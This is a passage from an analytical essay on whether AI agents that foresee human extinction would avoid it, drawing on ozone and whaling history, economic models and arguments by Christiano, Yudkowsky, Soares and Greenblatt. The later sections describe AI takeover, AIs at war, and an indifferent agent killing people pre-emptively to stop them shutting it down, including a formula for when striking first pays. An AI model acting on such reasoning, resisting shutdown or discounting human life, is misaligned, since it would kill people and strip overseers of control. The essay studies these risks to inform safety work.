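Recovery is slow because the gases stay in the air for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the recovery dates projected in the 2022 scientific assessment. If policies stay as they are, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of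 Ozone Depletion* (2026).

A single year's ozone hole can mislead in either direction about whether the ozone layer is recovering. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, with a peak loss of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. The next year's hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of measurements. NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes its size to an unusually powerful ring of winds around Antarctica and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had held as much of the ozone-destroying chemicals as it did in 2000.

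Replacing CFCs has itself caused some of the delay in ozone recovery. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* explains that the expected date for ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine to fall to pre-1980 levels slipped from 2049 in a 2006 report to 2066 in the 2022 assessment. This was partly because of better modelling, and partly because old equipment and legal production had leaked more than expected. The treaty allows companies to make ozone-depleting substances as raw material for other chemicals, since the factory is supposed to use them up. Eos' *Repairing the Ozone Layer May Take Longer Than Expected* reports that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, partly to make the gases that replaced CFCs. About 3.6 percent escapes, rather than the 0.5 percent forecasters had assumed, and leaks at that rate could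 delay full recovery by 6 to 11 years.

Many of the replacement gases were also strong greenhouse gases, and countries had to amend the treaty in 2016 to reduce them. Monitoring is also incomplete. Air measurements show more of one such gas, HFC-23, than countries report releasing, and nobody has fully explained the gap. The treaty has held up despite these problems because its members meet every year and can correct it. They have had decades to do so, and none of the mistakes was fatal.

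### When killing the last whale pays

Whaling tests whether foresight protects a victim that can't bargain. *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark, 1973) describes an owner who controls an entire animal population, predicts its growth perfectly and wants only the greatest profit over time. Such an owner may make the most money by killing every animal. Overhunting is usually explained by the fact that nobody owns the whales, so any whale that one ship spares can be caught by the next. Clark's result shows that even a single owner who plans for the long term might not spare them.

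Suppose the owner has 1,000 whales, that each brings a profit of $10,000, and that the herd can grow by at most 4 percent a year. Killing only the yearly increase of 40 whales earns $400,000 a year for ever. Killing all of them earns $10 million at once, and at 7 percent interest that sum pays $700,000 a year for ever. In general, if $N$ is the number of whales, $\pi$ the profit on each, $r$ the herd's highest growth rate and $\delta$ the rate at which money grows, slaughter pays better when

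$$\delta\,\pi N > r\,\pi N,\qquad\text{that is, when }\delta>r.$$

The number of whales, $N$, and the profit per whale, $\pi$, cancel out, so the comparison has the same result for the last few whales as for the first thousand, and a higher profit per whale doesn't save them. Slow-breeding animals are in the most danger, such as the blue whale, which bears one calf every two or three years.

This simple version leaves out the cost of the search. The last whales in an ocean are hard to find, so a living whale is worth something to the owner beyond its calves, because a denser herd is cheaper to hunt. Let $x$ be the size of the herd, $F(x)$ its yearly growth, $p$ the price of a whale and $c(x)$ the cost of catching one, which rises as the herd shrinks. The yearly return on leaving one more whale alive is then

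$$F'(x)+\frac{-c'(x)\,F(x)}{p-c(x)}.$$

The first term is the extra growth, and the second is the saving on future hunts. Clark's conditions for extermination are that even the last animals sell for more than they cost to catch, $p>c(0)$, and that the discount rate $\delta$ is sufficiently higher than the population's maximum growth rate.

If costs climb ever more steeply as whales become scarce, a discount rate of more than twice the growth rate is enough to make killing the whole herd the most profitable choice. With costs of that shape, $-c'(x)\,x$ is at most $c(0)-c(x)$, which is less than $p-c(x)$ by the first condition. The second term is therefore less than $F(x)/x$, the herd's growth rate, which never exceeds $r$. The first term never exceeds $r$ either, so the total return is below $2r$. By this reckoning, an owner who can earn more than 8 percent elsewhere should kill every whale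 in a herd that grows by at most 4 percent.

Later work narrowed the conditions under which extinction is the owner's best choice in some cases and widened them in others. Clark assumed that the owner could sell any number of whales at the same price. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Lee and Pannu, 1979) showed that when the benefit of a catch doesn't rise in proportion to its size, a high interest rate makes extinction the best choice only if the population is already small. An expected rise in price can also save the animals, because an owner who waits gains from the higher price as well as the herd's growth. But some populations die out by themselves once they fall below a minimum size. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) showed that if such a population starts small enough, the owner does best to kill it off at any discount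 rate, however patient they are, because sparing it would bring little or nothing.

In all these models, the owner foresees the extinction exactly and has no competitors. The animals die out because the owner values them only as a source of income.

### Who stopped the whalers

Real whalers had competitors as well as high discount rates. The International Whaling Commission, which the whaling countries set up under a 1946 treaty, at first gave all the Antarctic fleets one shared quota, so each fleet raced to catch as much as it could before the season closed. The quota also counted one blue whale as two fin whales, regardless of which species was more depleted.

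In the early 1960s, the International Whaling Commission appointed a small group of population experts, who warned that catches had to fall steeply and predicted the next season's fin whale catch almost exactly. The commission's members still took several years to cut the quota to a level the whales could sustain. By the early 1970s, only a few hundred Antarctic blue whales remained from an original population of perhaps 240,000. The commission had protected the species in the mid-1960s, but Soviet fleets secretly kept killing protected whales. Over three decades, they left roughly 180,000 whales of various species out of their reports.

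Clark's first condition did not hold for the blue whale, which probably helped to save it. Searching an ocean for a few hundred whales costs more than they are worth. This protection was limited, though, because a fleet that covered its costs by hunting fin whales could still kill any blue whale it came across.

The push for a complete ban came largely from people who had no money in whaling. Recordings of humpback song sold widely in the 1970s, campaigners steered small boats between whales and harpoons, and a United Nations conference in 1972 called for a ten-year halt. Countries without whaling fleets joined the commission, and in 1982 it voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial quotas to zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan objected, then withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds.

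Concern for whales was therefore enough to change the outcome, but by then it had little to overcome. Vegetable oils and petroleum had replaced most uses of whale oil, and Britain and the Netherlands had given up Antarctic whaling in the 1960s because it was no longer profitable. Many of the countries that voted for the ban gave up nothing. Norway and Japan had more at stake. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under a formal objection, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same. The campaign suggests that people will protect outsiders from a foreseen harm when they lose little by it, and that they may do so only after most of the victims have died.

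### Would the same things protect people from machines?

Three famous cases can't show how often foresight prevents harm. When a chemist rejects a dangerous compound before anyone sells it, there is no disaster to investigate and usually no record that a historian would notice. A company that sells one leaves behind victims, lawsuits and archives. The historical record therefore probably understates how often foresight prevents ordinary harms. But it may also understate the risk of extinction, because only survivors can study it, as with the fossil record.

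The Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, succeeded mainly because ozone loss threatened the people who decided on it. AI agents don't get skin cancer, though they would have some interest in an ozone layer because ultraviolet light ages plastics and paint. Even so, a better coating would be cheaper for them than a treaty. If an automated economy damaged something that only living things need, AI agents would lack the main reason people had to act, unless their firms were loyal to human owners who would also be harmed.

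People could also act against companies that harmed them. Consumers stopped buying spray cans, voters supported bans, and dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies over climate change. Lawsuits over foreseen harm depend on records such as Exxon's memos, and automated firms might keep far more complete ones. But a boycott works only if the firm needs human customers, and a lawsuit works only if somebody enforces the judgment. Whales had no money or legal standing, so they had to rely on people who cared about them. If the economy no longer needed humans as workers or customers, their position would be closer to the whales' than to American consumers'.

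Faster growth would strengthen Clark's argument for liquidation. In an economy that doubled every year, money could earn something like 100 percent a year. No whale herd and hardly any forest or fishery can grow that fast, so an owner who counted only income would have reason to turn nearly all of them into capital. The argument also affects humans because they occupy land, and such an owner would compare a farm's income with what solar panels could earn on the same land. But rapid growth would also make kindness easier to afford. Sparing the 1,000 whales means giving up $10 million, and a fortune of $100 million that doubled every year would pass $100 billion within ten years, so an owner who cared about the whales even slightly would hardly notice the expense.

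Governments would also have to respond much sooner than they did in any of these cases. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's prediction and the Montreal Protocol. Damage that doubled every five years would grow about sixfold in that time. If it doubled every year, it would grow more than 8,000-fold. AI agents might find substitutes faster than DuPont did, but faster chemists wouldn't have changed DuPont's decision to drop its search when it no longer expected to need the results.

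The human cases may be too pessimistic in one respect, because developers have more control over what AI agents care about than anyone had over Exxon's motives. A corporation's directors answer to shareholders, and its scientists can only warn them. A single AI agent with a strong aversion to killing bystanders could both forecast side effects and decide what to do about them, and thousands of firms could run copies of it. Concern about harm would then influence a factory's design from the start, whereas whale campaigners took more than a decade to organise theirs. But firms could also recreate Exxon's division of labour by having one agent forecast the effects of a leak and another, trained only to cut costs, decide whether to repair it.

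## If AI agents foresaw human extinction, would they avoid it?

Suppose that the agents in an AI economy can predict that their activity will kill everyone, and that they could prevent the deaths and stay in business. They can't plead ignorance or a thin profit margin, so the outcome depends on what they want. Let $\lambda$ be the weight an agent gives to human survival, $V$ the value of that survival to somebody who cared about nothing else, and $C$ the cost of preserving it. The agent spares humans if

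$$\lambda V > C.$$

This is the earlier test for restraint, applied to an agent that is certain its restraint would work. Somebody who cared only about human survival would give up everything for it, so $V$ equals $R$, all the resources the agent ever expects to control. Dividing by $R$ gives

$$\lambda > \frac{C}{R}.$$

If sparing humans takes a tenth of an agent's resources, the agent will spare them only if more than a tenth of its concern is for them. If sparing them takes a billionth, slightly more than a billionth is enough.

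### The case that sparing humans is cheap

The best-known estimate of the cost compares Earth with the Sun. A very advanced economy might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, and it would have to leave a gap for the light that reaches Earth. The Sun shines in every direction, and a planet of radius $r$ at a distance $d$ intercepts only

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2}=\frac{(6.4\times10^{6})^2}{4\,(1.5\times10^{11})^2}\approx 4.5\times10^{-10}$$

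of its output, or about half a billionth. Keeping the people alive without the rest of the planet would take even less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. Crops turn roughly 1 percent of the light they receive into food, so feeding everyone under lamps might take 80 terawatts. That is more than four times what humans use now, but less than a thousandth of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

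Paul Christiano thinks that avoiding human extinction would mainly delay AIs. In the discussion of Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that machines developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow them down by more like a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar guess in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, and estimates that AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach. The fraction is so small because other stars and galaxies will stay within reach for billions of years. If they slipped out of reach at an even rate over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose one part in 120 billion.

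Christiano compares this with human generosity. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would pay far more than that to preserve the environment, or even to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. On these figures, an AI could be extremely selfish by human standards and still spare us.

Keeping Earth as it is may take more than a gap in the collectors, though. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) calculates that only a sphere extending beyond Earth's orbit could let life continue here, and that even this would warm the planet. A partial sphere a little over twice as far from the Sun as Earth is could generate 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3°C. Peters sized it by the materials available in the solar system, so the result doesn't mean that machines would have to give up the other 96 percent. But an agent that wanted more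 power might have to cool Earth artificially, and moving people into shelters could take fewer resources.

### An agent that gives humans no weight

Yudkowsky brings up the half-billionth to reject the argument people base on it. He puts the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune at $170 billion. The same fraction of that is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. If $\lambda$ is zero, so is $\lambda V$, and the agent will let humans die to avoid any cost, however small. Clark's whale owner, who valued whales only as income, was in the same position with whales. Soares adds that an indifferent agent needn't choose between the Sun and the Earth, since it can take both.

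Readers objected that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, over a million times the $77, so anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare something for others would have been right. Other readers answered that he gave to causes he chose, and that humans would be only one of many causes an AI might support. One of them suggested that earlier generations of AI might have as good a claim as humans to an Earth of their own.

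Yudkowsky's example shows, as he intended, that a low price can't replace concern. It gives no evidence about whether an AI would have any concern. Humans would also be in a better position than a stranger asking for money, because they would be asking to keep a planet they already live on.

Humans might instead offer the agent something in return. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's illustration, one country needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while the other needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, the first works 26 hours and the second works 50. If the first makes extra buns and trades them for hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours.

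But the law assumes that both countries survive and keep their land. Suppose that an acre feeds one person, whose work is worth $10,000 a year to the machines, and that solar panels on the same acre would earn $50,000. Trade would benefit both sides, but the machines would gain more by taking the acre. The horse population fell in much the same way after people began buying cars. *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states more generally that humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem.

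One critic of Yudkowsky replies that an agent that takes things by force faces resistance from its victims, legal and social obstacles, and distrust from other agents. These deterrents could well outweigh the value of the atoms in a human body, since an agent can get atoms elsewhere. They protect people less from side effects, because a chemical firm can leak a gas without fighting anybody, and its rivals may never find out which plant the gas came from.

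### Expansion starts on Earth

The estimates of a billionth or less divide what AIs would give up to avoid human extinction by everything they might reach over billions of years. An automated firm may have no plans on that scale. Its mines and factories start on Earth, where its early growth does the damage. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) models Earth-like planets on which energy use keeps growing exponentially, and finds that the waste heat harms the biosphere and eventually leaves no liquid water. Christiano also considers the by-products of rapid industrialisation a much more important danger than a Dyson sphere.

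The earlier figures for waste heat allow a rough check on Christiano's guess of a month. If the machines limit their heat to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, instead of going on to a dangerous 10 percent, they give up 3.3 doublings of industry on Earth. At one doubling a year, this delays them by 3.3 years, or less if they can build in space in the meantime. That is up to 40 times Christiano's guess, but still only a third of a billionth of ten billion years. An agent patient enough to care about distant galaxies would therefore lose very little by sparing humans, even if Christiano badly underestimated the delay.

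A firm in a race would see the same delay very differently. If its rivals double every year, a month's pause leaves it smaller relative to them by

$$1-2^{-1/12}\approx 5.6\%,$$

and a pause of 3.3 years leaves it 90 percent smaller. If doublings took only a week, a single month would cost it 95 percent. The ratio $C/R$ could therefore be less than a billionth or more than nine-tenths, depending on whether $R$ stands for the whole future or for the firm's place among its competitors.

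Greenblatt accepts that slight concern might not be enough for AIs that are impatient, or that are competing in an industrial race and can't coordinate. He adds that AIs might never get around to acting on it. A billionth of a $10 billion company's revenue is $10, less than it costs to have an employee read a memo on the subject. People and organisations rarely pursue such small priorities well, though Greenblatt thinks AIs might do better.

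Soares suggests that an indifferent agent might also burn the living world for fuel, to get started sooner. He recalls, but hasn't checked, that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight supplies in a day. Burning it all would therefore give the agent, at best, a one-time gain of about ten days of sunlight. That would be worth having for an agent with no concern for life, or for one at war with a rival, but almost any concern for life would outweigh it.

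It also matters whether one agent can save humans by itself. Keeping the whole Earth livable requires nearly all the agents to hold back. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent 99 percent chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004 percent. A sealed shelter needs only one sponsor. If each agent has just a 1 percent chance of paying for one, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.99^{1000}$, which is over 99.99 percent. The real chances would be less extreme, because agents running copies of the same model would tend to make the same choice. Still, weak concern for humans spread across many agents could prevent extinction even if it didn't save the atmosphere, provided that the other agents left the shelter alone.

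### What a little concern might be for

Christiano thinks an AI is fairly likely to care at least a little about humans. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone can examine, and he estimates that they devote well over a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. Developers also train AI models on text by people who value kindness, and reward the models for treating users well.

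Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would produce the right sort of concern. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the supplement to their book, compares such an AI to people who love nature but would remove its cruellest parasites if they could. An AI that liked humans might likewise edit them. Even an AI that devoted a billionth of the universe to giving free people what they want could misinterpret that goal. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for human extinction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever. It might also count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

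Most of these examples leave humans alive, so they are better evidence that a slightly caring AI could make life miserable than that it would let everyone die. Part of the dispute is about what counts as death. Soares counts humanity as killed if an AI replaces people with an improved imitation, and Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI copies their minds into a computer against their wishes.

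Greenblatt has put rough probabilities on all this, assuming that AIs have already seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. He gives 85 percent to their having at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and about 20 percent to the motivation not being enough. The chance that it exists and works is then

$$0.85\times0.8=68\%.$$

After allowing for AIs that care much more, among other things, he puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at 15 percent. This is the part of his estimate closest to side-effect extinction. Adding AIs that kill people to gain power, or because they want them dead, brings the total to about 25 percent. He describes the notes as low-effort. One reader who shared many of his intuitions couldn't put the chance of AIs caring even a little above 10 to 15 percent.

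Researchers could narrow this disagreement by measuring how much AI agents will sacrifice for people. The power-grid experiment described earlier suggests that $\lambda$ varies widely between models and developers can influence it. The experiment doesn't show what a far more capable agent would do when nobody could stop it.

### How foresight could make things worse

An agent that predicts human deaths can also predict how people will react. Once they learn that the machines' heat is going to kill them, they will probably try to shut the machines down. Suppose that they would succeed with probability $q$ and that the agent would then lose $L$. If killing them first costs $K$ and guarding against them costs $M$, an indifferent agent does best to strike first when

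$$K<qL \quad\text{and}\quad K<M.$$

The deaths would then be a means of protecting the factories, and no longer just a by-product of running them. Cyanobacteria couldn't anticipate resistance from anaerobes, so they never had a reason to attack them.

Soares gives another reason for striking first. People who have built one superintelligent AI could build a second, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them all. One commenter disagrees, arguing that even several AI guards for each human would take few resources compared with feeding that human. Christiano thinks a moderately advanced machine civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, humans are most at risk from AIs that can kill them but aren't yet strong enough to safely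 ignore them.

Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A delay of a few days would hardly matter to AIs as a group, but one of them could lose a large share of everything if a rival got ahead. An agent that foresees this has a reason to hurry and to seize whatever humans own. He thinks extinction from AIs' complete indifference is possible, but less likely than extinction from such wars, killings during a takeover, or AIs whose goals conflict with human survival for some other reason.

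An agent with foresight could also close refuges that a blind process would leave open. Many anaerobes survived the rise of oxygen by living in mud and deep water, where nothing was looking for them. Humans are also widely spread, and a RAND Corporation scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they would be hard to wipe out. Killing 99.99 percent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. But an agent that wanted no survivors could list refuges such as islands, mines and submarines in advance and stop people from reaching them.

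An indifferent agent has no such wish. It would close a refuge only if it feared the people inside or had a use for the site, although a fast-growing economy might find a use for most sites. Extremely fast growth could also eliminate refuges without any planning. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also from the book's supplement, cites a calculation by Rob Freitas, who studies the theory of microscopic machines. He calculated that such machines, using air and sunlight, could multiply until they blacked out the sky and consumed the biosphere in less than three days. Nobody has built anything like them, and building them may be very difficult.

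### How foresight could help

An agent that expects to learn more may want to avoid a loss it can't undo. *epistle to the successor*, an appeal written to a future AI, argues that preserving the biosphere might be cheaper than destroying it and recreating it later. Let $u$ be the probability that the agent will one day want living humans, and $B$ what they would then be worth to it. Keeping them pays if

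$$uB>C.$$

If sparing humans takes a billionth of the agent's resources and $u$ is one in a million, humans would have to be worth more than a thousandth of everything the agent has for sparing them to be worthwhile. The agent could also keep most of its options open by storing genomes and records and letting the people die. The epistle replies that humans brought back from the dead would be much less inclined to trust the agent.

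The possible reactions of other powerful agents might give an AI a better reason for caution. An AI that kills the people who made it shows potential partners how it treats those who can't fight back, and they may refuse to deal with it. Greenblatt also considers the possibility that the AI will meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive. But another AI might regard humans much as people regard rocks, and see no betrayal in their deaths. The argument is weakest for a single AI with no rivals, because the only agents it would have to worry about are ones it has never met.

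In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training AIs to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. The more averse to risk an AI is, the smaller the payment needed to keep it from rebelling. Suppose that an agent's satisfaction with $x$ million dollars is $1-e^{-x}$. A guaranteed million dollars gives it 0.63, while a rebellion with an even chance of winning the universe gives it only 0.5 on average, so it takes the million.

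The proposal is more promising for preventing rebellion than for preventing side effects. A firm that can leak its gas without endangering itself has no reason to be cautious, so somebody would have to pay it to stop. Paying it works only as long as humans own something the machines can't simply take.

People can also give an agent with foresight rules that no bacterium could follow, such as never doing anything it expects to kill someone. An agent that obeys this rule doesn't compare $\lambda V$ with $C$, so the size of $C$ doesn't affect its choice. One commenter on Soares's post thinks AIs trained on human culture may by default acquire a similar constraint, a respect for the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI would leave existing humans alone, though it would have no wish to create humans.

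A strict rule is hard to apply to small probabilities, because almost any factory might kill somebody. Suppose each agent is allowed to accept a one-in-a-million risk of causing extinction, and agents across the economy make 100,000 independent decisions that each carry this risk. The chance of extinction is then almost 10 percent, even though every agent followed the rule. The limit would have to apply to the whole economy, so the agents would need to share their forecasts.

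### Intended and foreseen deaths

The wording of such a rule matters too. If it forbids only killing on purpose, the chemical firm's agent can obey it and still leak the gas, because the deaths would be a side effect. The doctrine of double effect, which grew out of Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century discussion of killing in self-defence, permits an act with a foreseen bad effect on four conditions. The act must be acceptable in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be important enough to justify the bad.

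In the standard example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory knowing that civilians nearby will die, and another bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. If the civilians survived, the first pilot's plan would still succeed and the second pilot's would fail. The same test distinguishes the two kinds of AI agent. The chemical firm would do just as well if people were immune to the gas, so their deaths are a side effect. An agent that poisons people to stop them from closing its plants would fail if they were immune, so harming them is a means to its goal.

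The doctrine doesn't excuse the chemical firm, because cheaper chemicals can't justify killing everyone. It is also hard to apply when the harm is very close to the aim. If an agent took human bodies apart for their atoms, someone might say it wanted only the atoms. The philosopher Philippa Foot described this difficulty in 1967 with the case of a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping the people behind him. If they blow him up with dynamite, they can hardly claim that they foresaw his death but intended only to clear the exit.

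Criminal law offers finer distinctions. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a pattern for state laws completed in 1962, recognises four states of mind, which the chemical firm can illustrate:

| State of mind | What it requires | The firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Aiming to cause the death | Releases the gas to get rid of people who might close the plant |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain that death will follow | Predicts the deaths and continues production |
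| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Sees a one-in-ten chance of deaths and continues production |
| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk it should have noticed | Never checks where the gas goes |

Cyanobacteria were not even negligent, because there was nothing they could have noticed.

"Deliberate indifference" is a legal term in the United States. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Farmer v. Brennan* that a prison official shows it only by knowing of a serious risk to a prisoner and disregarding it. For an AI agent, it means foreseeing that people will or may well die, giving their deaths no weight, and carrying on. The term covers the middle two rows of the table when the agent doesn't care. An agent that never checks may be indifferent, but not deliberately, and an agent that wants people dead isn't indifferent to them.

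### What the label changes

A given amount of gas kills the same number of people in all four rows, but the law treats the rows differently. Under the Model Penal Code, killing somebody is murder if it is done on purpose, knowingly, or through recklessness that shows extreme indifference to human life.

Ordinary people also tend to blame indifference heavily. In an experiment published in 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a New York park about a company chairman who learns that a profitable programme will harm the environment, says he doesn't care, and approves it. Of them, 82 percent said he had harmed the environment intentionally. A second group heard the same story, except that the programme would help the environment, and only 23 percent said he had helped it intentionally. Whether an AI agent can deserve blame is disputed, but its owners and developers can, and its stored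 forecasts would be evidence of what they could have known.

Punishing firms more severely for harms they predicted than for harms they overlooked gives them a reason not to look for them. If a firm would pay 100 for deaths it had predicted and 20 for deaths it had negligently overlooked, a forecast could cost it 80. Lawmakers can remove this incentive by making firms pay the same amount whatever they knew. Extinction is harder to deter because no court would be left to impose a penalty afterwards, so the penalty would have to come earlier, for creating the risk.

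An agent that foresees human extinction can also change its plans before anyone dies. Unlike the cyanobacteria that produced oxygen, it could respond if people showed it that it had overestimated the cost of a cleaner process, or offered to pay the difference. Arguments about the value of human life would persuade it only if it already gave human life some weight. If it gave none, people would have to rely on payments, threats or retraining, all of which require some remaining power over the agent.
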